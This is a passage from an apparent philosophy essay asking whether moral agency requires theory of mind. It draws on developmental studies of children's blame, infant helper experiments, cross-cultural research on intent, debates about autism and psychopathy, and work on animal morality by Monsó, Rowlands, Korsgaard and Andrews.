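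The researchers counted a child's answers only if she had correctly said what the character wanted and what actually happened. Four-year-olds still condemned the accident 59% of the time, even though they knew Jack hadn't wanted to break the mirror. The story was close to the limit of what they could follow, since the researchers had to discard 28% of their responses.

The children also came to treat naughtiness and punishment differently. To avoid any influence from earlier questions, the researchers looked at each child's first answer about the first story:

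| | Called the character naughty | Would punish the character |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

Four-year-olds showed no such gap between the two questions, but it appeared at five and grew until eight. Intentions affected judgements of naughtiness first and judgements of punishment later. Cushman and colleagues reason that if only theory of mind or self-control were developing, both judgements should have changed together, because both need those abilities equally. They conclude that children acquire a new idea of wrongdoing, based on what a person was trying to do, and that this idea then limits whom they are willing to punish. In *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children’s Partner Choice Versus Punishment*, Martin, Leddy and colleagues (2022) similarly found that intentions affect whom children want to deal with again before they affect punishment.

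If this is right, understanding beliefs helps a child to recognise an excuse, but she has to learn separately that excuses reduce blame. Anyone answering a child's complaint has to allow for the possibility that she hasn't learned this yet. For example, a father who tells his four-year-old that he stepped on her drawing by accident may find that she believes him and is just as angry.

### Infants, helpers and hinderers

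A well-known 2007 experiment seemed to find moral evaluation much earlier. Six- and ten-month-olds watched a puppet fail to climb a steep hill. One puppet then bumped the climber up the hill and another bumped it down. Given a choice between these two, the infants tended to reach for the helper (described in Hamlin, 2015, *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*). To prefer the helper for what it did, an infant would have to see that the climber was trying to reach the top, but would not have to attribute any beliefs to the climber. The result therefore suggested that people start to evaluate one another with very little theory of mind.

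Critics soon argued that even this credited infants with too much. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed that infants might simply like whichever puppet they associated with the climber bouncing, a lively event in the helping scene. Hamlin replied with new experiments that tested bouncing against social cues, and concluded that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal.

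Other laboratories then had trouble finding the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In a much larger replication, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper (results reproduced in Neuroscience News, *Study Challenges the Idea of Innate Morality*). In a control version with a lifeless object in place of the climber, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed from chance.

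In 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference. It used a different scene with a ball and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, but it is harder to interpret, because infants look at things for reasons other than liking them.

The hill experiment failed to replicate, so it is now poor evidence that people judge others before they understand beliefs. The failure doesn't support the opposite view, since infants might have preferences that the experiment doesn't bring out. Step (2) doesn't depend on whether infants have such preferences, because an infant can prefer the helper without demanding anything of the hinderer.

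### Where a mistake is no excuse

Most research on intentions and blame comes from large industrial societies. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) gave similar stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two were Western. The stories were about stealing, hitting someone, poisoning a well and eating a forbidden food. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

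Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high for the more intentional versions. They were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times for poisoning, but only 1.5 times for the forbidden food. The effect of intent also varied widely between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, the rural Western community, and was not significant overall among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In some societies, people judged a man who put insecticide in the water supply, believing it was safe, nearly or exactly as harshly as one who knew it was poison.

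Barrett and colleagues therefore reject the strong hypothesis that people everywhere take a person's reasons into account in most moral judgements. They accept a weaker hypothesis that reasons play some part in every society. In a second set of stories, one man strikes another. People everywhere were more lenient if he was defending himself or needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. On Yasawa, however, people were not more lenient if he had a history of mental illness or had mistaken a playful scuffle for a real fight.

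The Yasawa result supports the weak hypothesis less than it first seems to. Onlookers can see an attacker or a fire, so they might accept self-defence and necessity from the man's situation, without considering what he believed. But only his belief could excuse a mistake. The islanders might have been unable to take that belief into account, or they might have understood it and thought it irrelevant.

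Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, distinguish three reasons why people in a society might make little use of mental states in moral judgement. They might be unable to consider them because nobody has taught them to. They might be able to but think it improper. Or they might seldom bother, perhaps because strict social roles leave individuals so little choice that their intentions explain little of their behaviour.

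Some communities discourage speculation about other people's minds. The Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea say that other minds are unknowable. In transcripts of their legal disputes, they almost never attribute a specific thought to anyone, and they argue that only God could know why a person committed an offence. Their reticence might be a matter of manners or of evidence, and neither would imply that they cannot form a view in private.

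An experiment on Yasawa gives better evidence about ability. Barrett and Saxe report that indigenous Fijians there judged accidents more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. But directing people's attention to thoughts first changed the Yasawans' judgements more than the other groups'. The Yasawans seem to have been able to consider a person's beliefs when judging them, though they usually did not.

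In the clearest case, from Madagascar, *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) examines the belief that incest brings catastrophe on a whole community even if the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people are thought to suffer, and everyone has to help repair the damage. Barrett and Saxe add that the same adults consider intention when someone kills a neighbour's chicken. Someone who killed it by accident should apologise and replace it, while someone who killed it on purpose should face a village assembly and pay punitive damages. These adults therefore recognise intentions but set them aside when judging incest.

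Western societies make exceptions too. A driver can't escape a speeding fine by saying she misread the speedometer, and Young and Saxe (2011) question whether intent matters in all moral judgements. Barrett and Saxe conclude that the role of mental states varies with context in every society, and that no society studied so far ignores them altogether. The second claim is less secure for Yasawa, because some of the evidence is leniency towards harm done in self-defence or out of necessity.

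Barrett and Saxe describe a review of ethnographic records in which 16 of 38 societies had some rules that imposed the same penalty for a harm, usually a death, whether or not anyone intended it. In 45 of 71, a group could share the guilt for what one member had done. Even a society that ignored intentions altogether would not be a counterexample to step (2), because these studies are about how people judge a wrongdoer's mind, while step (2) concerns what the person answering a claim must understand about the claimant.

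Suppose that under such rules a man has to help pay for a killing his cousin committed without his knowledge. He has no intention of his own to explain, so he needn't work out what the dead man's family think he meant. But he has to understand that they are demanding payment from him and what they would accept as settlement. If he pays only because families who don't pay get attacked, he is giving in to a threat, and behaviour reading could be enough for that.

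## What autism and psychopathy show about the requirement

One way to test whether morality requires theory of mind is to see whether people who lack it can make and answer claims. Philosophers have tried this by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. On a description common in the early 2000s, psychopaths read other people's minds well but don't care what others think or feel, while autistic people have trouble reading minds but are often unusually conscientious. If both parts of this description are right, theory of mind is not enough to make someone moral, and people can be moral without it, at least in its usual form.

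Autism threatens step (4) of the argument but psychopathy does not, because that step says only that theory of mind is necessary for taking part in a moral community. The threat depends on what kind of difficulty autistic people have, since someone who works out slowly what others think still has theory of mind. Autistic adults make promises, complain, apologise and forgive, so by any ordinary standard they belong to the moral community, and a theory that leaves them out is mistaken.

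### Kennett's Kantian conclusion

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argued that a lack of empathy does not explain why psychopaths are amoral, as is popularly thought, because autistic people also lack empathy but are not amoral. She took this to support Immanuel Kant against David Hume, who based morality on sympathy. For Kant, reason requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Kennett thinks autistic people have a motive she calls "reverence for reason" and that psychopaths lack it.

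One of Kennett's examples comes from the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, who once met a person sobbing too hard to answer questions about what would help. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than nothing, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees this as a concern to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. She accepts that autistic people may find it hard to discover other people's interests, but says they can still see those interests as "reason-giving in the same way as one's own" (quoted in Driver, *Caring and Empathy*, 2010).

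Her other main example is Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist who told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she kept a mental library of "videotapes" of how people had behaved, which she replayed to predict what people would do in similar situations. Sacks also wrote that she had to compute other people's intentions and states of mind, so she seems to have used the tapes to infer what people were thinking, by a slower method than most people use. If she could answer claims by behaviour reading alone, step (2) would be false.

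Mara Bollard doubts that either example shows reverence for reason. In *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013), she suggests that Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or just to comfort the person. Only the first motive would satisfy Kant. Michael Slote similarly suspects that the people in Kennett's examples mostly wanted to fit in. These doubts weaken Kennett's case for Kant, but they don't count against autistic people in particular. Many non-autistic people also hug a crying colleague because it would look bad not to, and we don't usually conclude that they are incapable of morality.

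### Four claims that cannot all be true

De Vignemont and Frith, in *Autism, Morality and Empathy* (2007), asked whether autism really challenges Hume's view. Driver sets out the puzzle as they formulated it:

- Empathy is the only source of morality.
- People who have no empathy should have no morality.
- Autistic people lack empathy.
- Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett rejects the claim that empathy is the only source of morality. According to Driver, Victoria McGeer also rejects it, but denies that Hume's followers need that claim. McGeer thinks other feelings can support moral agency, including a strong desire for order, which she thinks lies behind many autistic people's concern with rules. She distinguishes compassion for others, concern about one's place in society, and concern about one's place in the cosmos, and suggests that a person's morality can draw on any of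 the three. Driver agrees that Hume's followers can do without empathy, if empathy means catching other people's emotions. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first has to suppress that kind of empathy to do the job well. Driver thinks what matters is caring about doing right and being able to reflect on what one cares about.

Later findings complicate the view that autistic people love social order. Across several studies, Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) found that autistic participants gave less support to "binding" values, such as loyalty and respect for authority, which hold groups together. Psychopathic people show nearly the opposite pattern in research that Levy cites in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), scoring lower than others on concern about harm and fairness but normally or almost normally on authority, loyalty and purity. McGeer could reply that someone may want rules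 to be consistent without caring who issues them. Questionnaires also record what people endorse, which may differ from what they do.

De Vignemont and Frith distinguish between an egocentric stance, which considers other people in relation to oneself, and an allocentric stance, which considers them independently of oneself. Someone could be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, a man might be outraged by an injustice to strangers and not notice that his own remark has just hurt his sister. Step (3) requires him to connect the two stances, because he must recognise that his principles apply to him too.

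Bollard rejects the claim that autistic people lack empathy. She argues that Kennett failed to distinguish cognitive empathy (knowing what others feel) from affective empathy (being moved by it). In one study that Bollard describes, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but when they did, they responded with feeling and tried to comfort the parent as often as the others did. Similarly, Grandin didn't notice that Sacks had arrived tired and thirsty, so she didn't offer him a drink. But she was deeply affected when he told her about a young man who had gouged out his own eyes.

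Bollard reads the evidence as showing that psychopaths have intact cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. *Feeling, caring, knowing*, which compared the two conditions in boys, supports the contrast. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than autistic boys or a comparison group about how the victim of an aggressive act felt. They also cared less about their own feelings.

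Bollard stays within a Kantian framework. She argues that affective empathy helps people notice when a situation calls for moral thought, and points out that Kant told people to visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding painful feelings. Dineen (2018), in *Kant, Emotion and Autism*, warns that Kantians who give emotion too large a role may again exclude some people from morality.

Bollard's correction removes Kennett's argument against Hume but leaves the challenge to step (4), because cognitive empathy is the kind of empathy that theory of mind involves. If Bollard is right, autistic people take part in morality even though they often find cognitive empathy difficult. But they still need some of it. Sinclair saw that the person was upset, and the autistic children comforted their parents only after noticing the distress. The examples therefore count against a version of (4)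 that requires quick, intuitive mindreading, but not against one that requires enough understanding to recognise distress when it is obvious or when somebody explains it.

### Harsher judgements of accidents

Autistic adults often pass the false-belief task, so researchers have looked for subtler differences. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (2011), Moran, Young and colleagues first had 13 autistic and 13 non-autistic adults read short stories, with ten seconds for each. The researchers then asked them about a character's false belief or about a picture that misrepresented the facts. The two groups did about equally well.

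In a second experiment, the autistic participants and 15 new non-autistic participants judged stories like the one about Grace and the powder. The two groups' judgments of harmless acts, failed attempts and deliberate harm did not differ reliably, but the autistic participants thought accidents were less permissible than the non-autistic participants did. Non-autistic participants clearly considered failed attempts worse than accidents, while autistic participants did not reliably distinguish them.

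Moran and colleagues concluded that the autistic participants gave too little weight to innocent intentions, and they offered two explanations. Theory of mind may develop late in autistic people and never reach its most demanding stage. Alternatively, autistic people may learn their own strategies, which work for simple questions about beliefs but not for weighing an innocent belief against a death.

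The result may instead reflect a stricter standard of care. Moran and colleagues concede that their questions have no correct answers, and someone who thinks Grace was careless will judge her harshly even if they understand her belief. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa also judged accidents harshly, and nobody takes this as a sign of a disorder. A sample of 13 people is also too small to show that autistic adults see no difference between a failed murder and an accident.

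The participants were unusual too, since the autistic group had an average IQ of 120. Researchers often call such people "high-functioning", a term Hens et al. (2019) avoid, partly because it doesn't always convey how well a person functions or how hard their daily life is. Most of the philosophical debate relies on autistic people who speak fluently and score well on intelligence tests, so it offers little evidence about how other autistic people understand or make claims.

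### Stout's argument against conversational theories

In *Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Nathan Stout uses autism to challenge theories of moral address, particularly Michael McKenna's, which models responsibility on a conversation. In McKenna's theory, a person acts in a way that others can interpret as showing good or ill will. They respond, perhaps by blaming her, and she then explains herself or apologises. To be responsible, she must understand how others might interpret her actions and be able to hold other people responsible.

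Stout argues that somebody could do all this without being fully responsible. He imagines Sandra, who has picked up a foreign language by watching its speakers. She can ask whether the train is on time, and knows when to ask, but has no idea which part of the sentence means "train". He also imagines Adam, an autistic man who has strong feelings when others are distressed, but can't easily identify his own emotions or theirs. Adam gets by with rules he has learned from past encounters. When someone blames him, he works out what he must be feeling from what people usually do in such situations. Stout thinks Adam can carry on McKenna's conversation, but partly by going through learned steps.

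Adam is less like Sandra than Stout suggests. Sandra can't make a new sentence, whereas Stout stipulates that Adam makes reliable moral judgements, which he could hardly do by repeating stock responses. Stout also anticipates the objection that either Adam doesn't understand what blame means, in which case McKenna can deny that he meets the conditions, or he does understand and seems to be a responsible person who sometimes has an excuse. Stout replies that Adam falls between the two, with the outward ability but not the insight that full responsibility requires. This will persuade only readers who already share Stout's intuition that Adam is not fully responsible.

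Much of the case also depends on alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own emotions. Stout reports that studies find severe alexithymia in at least half of autistic people, which could leave many without it. He also cites evidence that alexithymia, not autism, predicts trouble recognising emotions in faces. He goes beyond his sources when he writes that autistic people tend to judge failed attempts as they judge harmless acts. He cites Moran and colleagues, but their autistic participants condemned failed attempts about as strongly as the other participants did. He also cites these experiments as replicating autistic children's failure on the false-belief task, but the autistic adults in them did well on it.

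Ordinary excuses fit the real cases better than partial exclusion from morality does. Bollard describes Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old who left his family in a Mexican border town and walked ten miles back to their hotel without telling anyone, not realising that they would worry. His ignorance is an excuse in Strawson's sense because it shows that he didn't disregard his family. Nothing in the story suggests that he couldn't understand their complaint once they explained it.

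*Autism, theory of mind, and the reactive attitudes* assumes, without endorsing either claim, that autism involves difficulty with theory of mind and that responsibility requires the reactive attitudes. It argues that even then, there is only a limited range of situations in which people should not blame an autistic person for something they would blame others for. Field (2021) goes further and bases moral appraisal on what others can reasonably expect of someone, without giving special weight to a particular set of moral reasons she must respond to.

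### Whose failure of understanding?

The belief that autistic people lack theory of mind goes back to the first Sally-Anne experiment in 1985, in which 16 of 20 autistic children gave the wrong answer. In 2019, the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and the rhetoric scholar M. Remi Yergeau reviewed the research that followed and argued that several well-known results had failed to replicate, and that different tests of theory of mind often give conflicting results about who has a problem. If they are right, a low score on one test is weak evidence about a person's general ability to understand others.

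Autistic people may still differ on harder tasks. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, those without intellectual disability usually pass even second-order false-belief tasks, but have more trouble explaining why a story character said something tactless or something he didn't mean. They may pass the false-belief tasks by reasoning in words, but a philosopher still can't use people who pass them as an example of people without theory of mind.

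The autistic sociologist Damian Milton questions the assumption that the problem lies in autistic people. In 2012, he argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences and ways of expressing themselves differ. He called this the "double empathy problem". On this view, a non-autistic manager who takes an autistic employee's flat voice for boredom has also failed at theory of mind.

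In 2020, the psychologist Catherine Crompton and her colleagues tested a version of this idea with a game in which each person retells a story to the next. Chains of autistic people preserved as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more, which fits Milton's account. In 2025, Crompton and a larger team repeated the experiment with 311 adults and found no significant difference among the three kinds of chain.

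The larger result weakens the evidence that mixed pairs communicate worse. It doesn't support the older view either, which would predict more errors wherever autistic people took part. But passing on a story is different from realising that a listener is hurt, so the experiment can't show whether the two groups misread each other's feelings.

Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* applies Milton's idea to philosophy. Its autistic author responds to Stout and to Deborah Barnbaum, whose book *The Ethics of Autism* excludes autistic people from the moral community. The essay argues that if difficulty understanding autistic people's minds limited anyone's moral agency, it would limit non-autistic people's too. Theirs might even be more limited, because society is arranged to suit them and they seldom have to think about what autistic people need. The author calls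 this a "double moral agency problem".

On this argument, step (2) would make the ability to answer claims depend partly on who is making them. That seems right, since a man may understand his neighbours' complaints easily and those of people from another country only with help. But a comment on the essay points out that some failures of empathy are moral failings rather than limits on ability. The manager could ask his employee whether she is bored. If he never bothers to ask, being bad at reading autistic people should not excuse him.

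Other scholars object to the standard philosophers have used to compare the two groups. Stenning, in *Understanding empathy through a study of autistic life writing* (2020), notes that writers have used the supposed deficit to suggest that autistic people are not fully moral. She questions whether there is a single psychological make-up, both common and morally valuable, that others fall short of. Chapman, in *On the Very Possibility of Autistic Thriving*, argues more broadly against treating autism as a barrier to being a person or living well. These objections don't refute step (2), which is about what it takes to answer a claim, not which sort of mind is best. But they are a reason not to set the required level of theory of mind by what comes easily to most people.

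### Perspective-taking when nobody asks for it

The description of psychopaths has also needed revision. Clinicians usually identify psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which covers emotional traits, such as shallow feelings and lack of remorse, as well as impulsive and antisocial conduct. In 1996, James Blair and colleagues gave stories to 25 psychopaths and 25 other people of similar age and IQ, who had to explain the characters' behaviour by inferring what the characters were thinking. Bollard reports that the psychopaths did as well as the other group.

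Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, asked whether psychopaths also take other people's perspectives when they have no reason to. In the task, as described in Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018), participants look at a picture of a human figure in a room with dots on the walls, some of which may be behind the figure. They report how many dots either they or the figure can see. Most people are slower to report either count when the two differ, even though what the figure sees is irrelevant when they report their own.

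The psychopathic prisoners' own view interfered as much as usual when they reported what the figure saw, but the figure's view interfered less than usual when they reported what they saw themselves. They could take the figure's perspective when the task required it, but were less likely to do so otherwise. *Thinking about Others' Minds* describes Drayton and colleagues' suggestion that this pattern may let psychopaths avoid dwelling on how their actions affect people. Psychopaths can work out what a victim believes in order to deceive her while ignoring what she feels.

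This interpretation depends on the task measuring perspective-taking. Other researchers have found that replacing the figure with an arrow, which has no viewpoint, slows people down in much the same way. The prisoners may just have been better at ignoring directional cues. That could still matter for morality, because people often notice others' needs while busy with something else. The man on the train, for example, wasn't trying to work out what anyone was thinking when he heard the gasp behind him.

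However, weak automatic perspective-taking can't explain why psychopaths and autistic people differ morally. Moran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which autistic adults answered a false-belief question correctly, but their eyes did not move in advance to where the mistaken person would look. If both experiments are right, members of both groups can work out what others think when asked but are less likely to do so spontaneously. The moral difference must then come from something else, such as how they respond once they know what others think.

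Brain imaging gives this some support. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports mixed results, but in two studies people with psychopathy or similar traits judged others' feelings as accurately as comparison groups while their brains responded differently. In one of these studies, the difference in brain response may have come from their first reaction to the picture rather than from working out what the character felt. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* found that psychopathic prisoners' brains responded fairly typically when they imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined another person in pain.

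### Whether a psychopath understands a moral claim

A person might know what someone else feels and still not understand why those feelings give him a reason to act. Psychologists have tried to test for this understanding by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Stout reports that autistic people draw this distinction as well as others do.

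The findings for psychopaths are harder to interpret. Levy describes a small study in which Blair found that psychopathic prisoners tended to say that every violation would be wrong even if it were permitted. Blair thought they were trying to seem reformed. To remove this incentive, Eyal Aharoni and two colleagues told prisoners in 2012 that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to say which. Prisoners who were more psychopathic did no worse overall, but those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse.

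Levy objects that the second experiment tested whether prisoners could predict what most people think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a society considers seriously wrong without agreeing with any of its judgements. Levy thinks many psychopaths know moral rules as the anthropologist does, but don't believe that another person's suffering makes an act wrong. They also have difficulty with mental time travel, the ability to revisit one's past and imagine one's future, and so, in his view, don't fully grasp what a person is. He argues that they can intend to hurt somebody but not to inflict the kind of harm that only a person can suffer, and that they therefore deserve much less blame than other offenders. Talbert would answer that a psychopath who knows his victim has plans and dismisses them shows enough contempt to be blamed for it.

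Denham doubts that psychopaths understand suffering as other people do. In *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (2011), she imagines someone who can't see what pictures depict, but can work it out from a rule book that matches patterns of lines and colours to familiar objects. He might correctly say that a painting shows a bowl of fruit without seeing fruit in it. Denham uses the comparison to defend the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's view that a person can't fully grasp another's inner life while remaining unmoved by it.

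If Denham is right, psychopaths lack a part of theory of mind that the story tasks fail to detect, so they do not show that theory of mind is insufficient for morality. But her view makes it hard to separate understanding a person's pain from caring about it, and a torturer who enjoys his victim's terror seems to understand it quite well. Her view also risks misdescribing autistic people, since Grandin's videotapes resemble the rule book, yet Grandin was moved by what she learned. Using a slow or explicit method to discover someone's feelings doesn't make a person indifferent to them.

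The contrast is clearest when no mindreading is necessary. Bollard describes Pete, a seventeen-year-old psychopath whose mother was ill and visibly in pain. When she asked him to fetch some things from the shops, he refused with what seemed to her extreme indifference. Explaining her situation again would probably not have helped, because he already knew that she was in pain and what she wanted. An explanation would have helped Grandin, who only needed to know that her guest was thirsty.

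## Animals and infants: morality without theory of mind

Autistic people and psychopaths all have some theory of mind, so comparing them can't show whether a being with none could be moral. Many animals may have none, yet dogs comfort people who are crying and rats free other rats from traps. If these animals act morally, then either step (2) is false or morality involves more than making and answering claims.

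### A dog that comforts without knowing why

The philosopher Florian Cova holds that helping someone for good reasons means caring about them, and that nobody can care about a person without understanding that the person has interests. Monsó disagrees in *Morality without mindreading*. She accepts that people use theory of mind when they judge one another, and perhaps whenever they act morally, but denies that every possible moral being must use it.

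In *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, Monsó gives the example of a dog, Higgins, who finds Jane crying on a couch, becomes distressed himself and rests his head on her lap. She assumes that Higgins only reads behaviour, in a sense she takes from the psychologist Daniel Povinelli. Such an animal has beliefs, and it can classify pursed lips and bristling hair as a threat and expect a charge to follow, but all its concepts of what others do are concepts of things it could observe. Higgins recognises tears, a certain posture and a certain smell as distress behaviour, but he has no idea that Jane is sad.

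Monsó says that he has "minimal moral empathy" if he meets four conditions:

1. He can detect distress behaviour in others.
2. Through some reliable mechanism, detecting it makes him catch the other's distress.
3. The emotion he catches is about the other's behaviour, so that he is distressed *that* Jane is crying.
4. The emotion includes an urge to do something friendly towards her.

The third condition excludes cases such as a flock taking off because one bird was startled. The other birds catch its fear, but they fear a predator and have no concern for the first bird.

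Monsó uses Mark Rowlands's account of how emotions can go wrong to explain why the emotion is moral. If Jane is only pretending to cry, Higgins's distress rests on a factual mistake. If she is really crying, but only because she is watching the end of *Titanic*, her crying isn't bad, so his distress is misguided. If his distress is not misguided, it must be true that Jane's distress is bad. In Rowlands's terms, the emotion "tracks" that moral proposition, even though Higgins could never think it.

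The whole argument then runs:

1. Behaviour is moral if it comes from a moral motive.
2. An emotion is a moral motive if it responds reliably to something morally important and moves the animal to act fittingly.
3. Distress is morally important, and distress behaviour is a reliable sign of it.
4. Higgins's emotion responds to distress behaviour, feels unpleasant and moves him to comfort Jane.
5. So Higgins has a moral motive, although he attributes no mental state to her.

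Higgins may also find the vacuum cleaner distressing, but the noise has no moral importance, so that reaction isn't moral. Ants free trapped nestmates too, but Monsó thinks they probably respond to a chemical signal without feeling anything. Higgins is more like a person who comforts a friend without first thinking "her distress is bad". Someone who needed that thought before helping might seem callous.

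Monsó anticipates the objection that distress is bad because of how it feels, which a behaviour reader knows nothing about. She replies that Higgins can be sensitive to distress without understanding what it is, much as people detect gas leaks by a smell that suppliers add to the gas. This is a good reply as long as distress and its outward signs occur together. But Higgins would comfort an actor rehearsing a sob and walk past a friend who was hiding her pain. He also doesn't know, as Monsó does, that distress matters morally. To him, the main difference between Jane and the vacuum cleaner may be that he approaches Jane and runs from the vacuum cleaner.

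### Helping or getting away

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2001 that distress caught from another person can't explain why anyone helps when leaving would be easier. If Jane's crying affects Higgins like bad music, he can go into another room. If he thinks of her as suffering, he will still have that thought in the next room. Monsó answers that if Higgins's distress is about Jane's crying, it can continue after he stops hearing her. She adds that people also escape thoughts of suffering, for example by changing the channel during a tragic news report.

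In 1964, Jules Masserman and colleagues found that rhesus monkeys refused to pull a chain that gave them food if it also gave another monkey an electric shock. One went without eating for twelve days. Sceptics suggested that the monkeys were only avoiding an unpleasant sight. In *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, Rowlands and Monsó reply that finding the sight unpleasant could be part of being concerned, as it is when parents hear their own children scream. This comparison doesn't show that the monkeys felt concern.

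In *Animal Moral Psychologies*, Monsó and Andrews review similar work on rats. In 2011, Inbal Bartal and colleagues found that rats opened a restrainer that held a cagemate, but generally left it shut if it was empty or held a toy rat. They kept freeing the cagemate even when it came out into a separate compartment, where the two couldn't meet. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing their cagemates but still opened a door to get chocolate, which suggests that an emotion motivated the helping.

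The rats may still have acted from an emotion other than concern. Other researchers argued that they wanted company, but rats that could free either a soaked rat or a dry one preferred to free the soaked one. Rats that had been in the water themselves were quicker to let another rat out of it, perhaps because they knew what it was like or because water now frightened them.

In the closest test of Nichols's objection, some of the free rats could escape into a dark compartment, where rats like to be. These rats opened the restrainer less often and more slowly than rats with no escape, but by the twelfth day all of them were opening it. Monsó and Andrews suggest that they were too frightened to help at first. This may be right, but a rat that had got used to the apparatus and wanted company might behave the same way. The experiments make it likely that rats help because of how they feel, but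 it is unclear whether the feeling is about the other rat.

### Korsgaard: asking whether one should

Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, describes a young elephant who tries to get a dying matriarch from another family back on her feet, and stays beside her for an hour as night falls. He argues that the elephant could be a moral subject, because having a motive is different from deserving praise for it. To illustrate the difference, he imagines that his wife has hypnotised him to want to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". The desire does motivate him, but he deserves no credit for mopping.

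The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that moral motives are an exception. An animal may flee because something looks frightening. A human being can also notice that her fear inclines her to flee, and ask whether she ought to. Korsgaard calls this ability normative self-government and considers it the essence of morality. On her view, the elephant's sympathy may be real but not moral, because the elephant can't ask whether she should act on it. Normative self-government requires applying theory of mind to oneself, since to assess a motive, a person has to recognise it as a fear or a desire.

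Rowlands reconstructs the reasoning behind such views as follows. A creature that can't examine its motives can't control them. If it can't control them, it makes no sense to say that it ought to resist them, and motives to which no "ought" applies are not moral. Rowlands disputes the first step, arguing that if desires can control an animal, thoughts about desires can control a person just as easily, so reflection only raises the same question of control about those thoughts.

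Rowlands is right that thinking about a motive doesn't guarantee control over it. But Korsgaard can answer that reflection lets a person consider a reason someone else offers. If Jane says "please leave me alone", a friend can see that his urge to hug her is no longer a good reason to do it. Higgins may learn to keep his distance when she uses that tone, but he can't see that she has given him a reason to stay away. Rowlands himself says that the ability to examine motives makes people responsible, because it lets them understand what they do.

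The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) sets out another reply to Korsgaard. Reflection may explain why moral demands have authority over us, but it doesn't follow that a creature must reflect to have moral feelings. People who jump into a river to save a stranger often don't stop to think. Korsgaard can accept this, because she requires only that they could have reflected.

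### Andrews on what an ape agent would need

Rowlands and Monsó claim only that animals are moral subjects. In *Ape Autonomy?*, Andrews (2013) asks whether great apes could be moral agents without a theory of mind, and examines two arguments that they could not.

The first is that a moral agent must be autonomous, which on Korsgaard's account requires knowing one's own reasons. Andrews objects that children don't begin to understand belief until about four, yet people treat them as beginners in morality well before that. She proposes a lower standard, on which an animal has some autonomy if it can tell intentional actions from unintentional ones and can deliberately change its own behaviour. In one experiment, chimpanzees were more impatient with a person who wouldn't give them food than with one who couldn't. A later study found no such difference, but Andrews points out that the people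 who supposedly couldn't give food could have reached around the barriers. There is less evidence that apes deliberately change their own behaviour. Orangutans watch a skilled action from a few inches away and then try it, but Andrews admits that researchers have not directly studied whether apes work at improving themselves.

She uses "theory of mind" narrowly, to mean understanding that people act for reasons made up of beliefs and desires. On the usual broader definition, a chimpanzee that tells "won't" from "can't" by attributing an intention already has some theory of mind. Her reply therefore shows at most that an agent could do without the concept of belief.

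The second argument is that a moral agent must foresee how her actions will affect others, and so must be good at predicting what people will do. Andrews replies that people seldom predict others by working out what they believe. They rely on what they know of someone's character, habits, mood and past behaviour. A passenger expects others to let people off the train before boarding, without considering what any of them believes. According to Andrews, people consider others' beliefs mainly when somebody does something odd. To find it odd, they must already know what is normal, so she concludes that understanding social norms comes before theory of mind.

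This infers too quickly that what is usual is required. Snow in May is unusual too, but it doesn't break a rule. Andrews's best evidence that apes have rules comes from chimpanzee hunts in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast. One chimpanzee drives a monkey through the trees, others block its way or chase it, and another waits in ambush. Drivers and ambushers usually get about a third as much meat as the chimpanzee that makes the catch, but an ambusher who correctly anticipates the prey and the other hunters gets an equal share. Andrews thinks the group expects this division and enforces it.

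She concludes only that an ape without theory of mind might know its group's norms, want to follow them and control itself to do so. She thinks many human beings get no further than that, but she doesn't claim to have shown that apes are moral agents.

### What apes know about other minds

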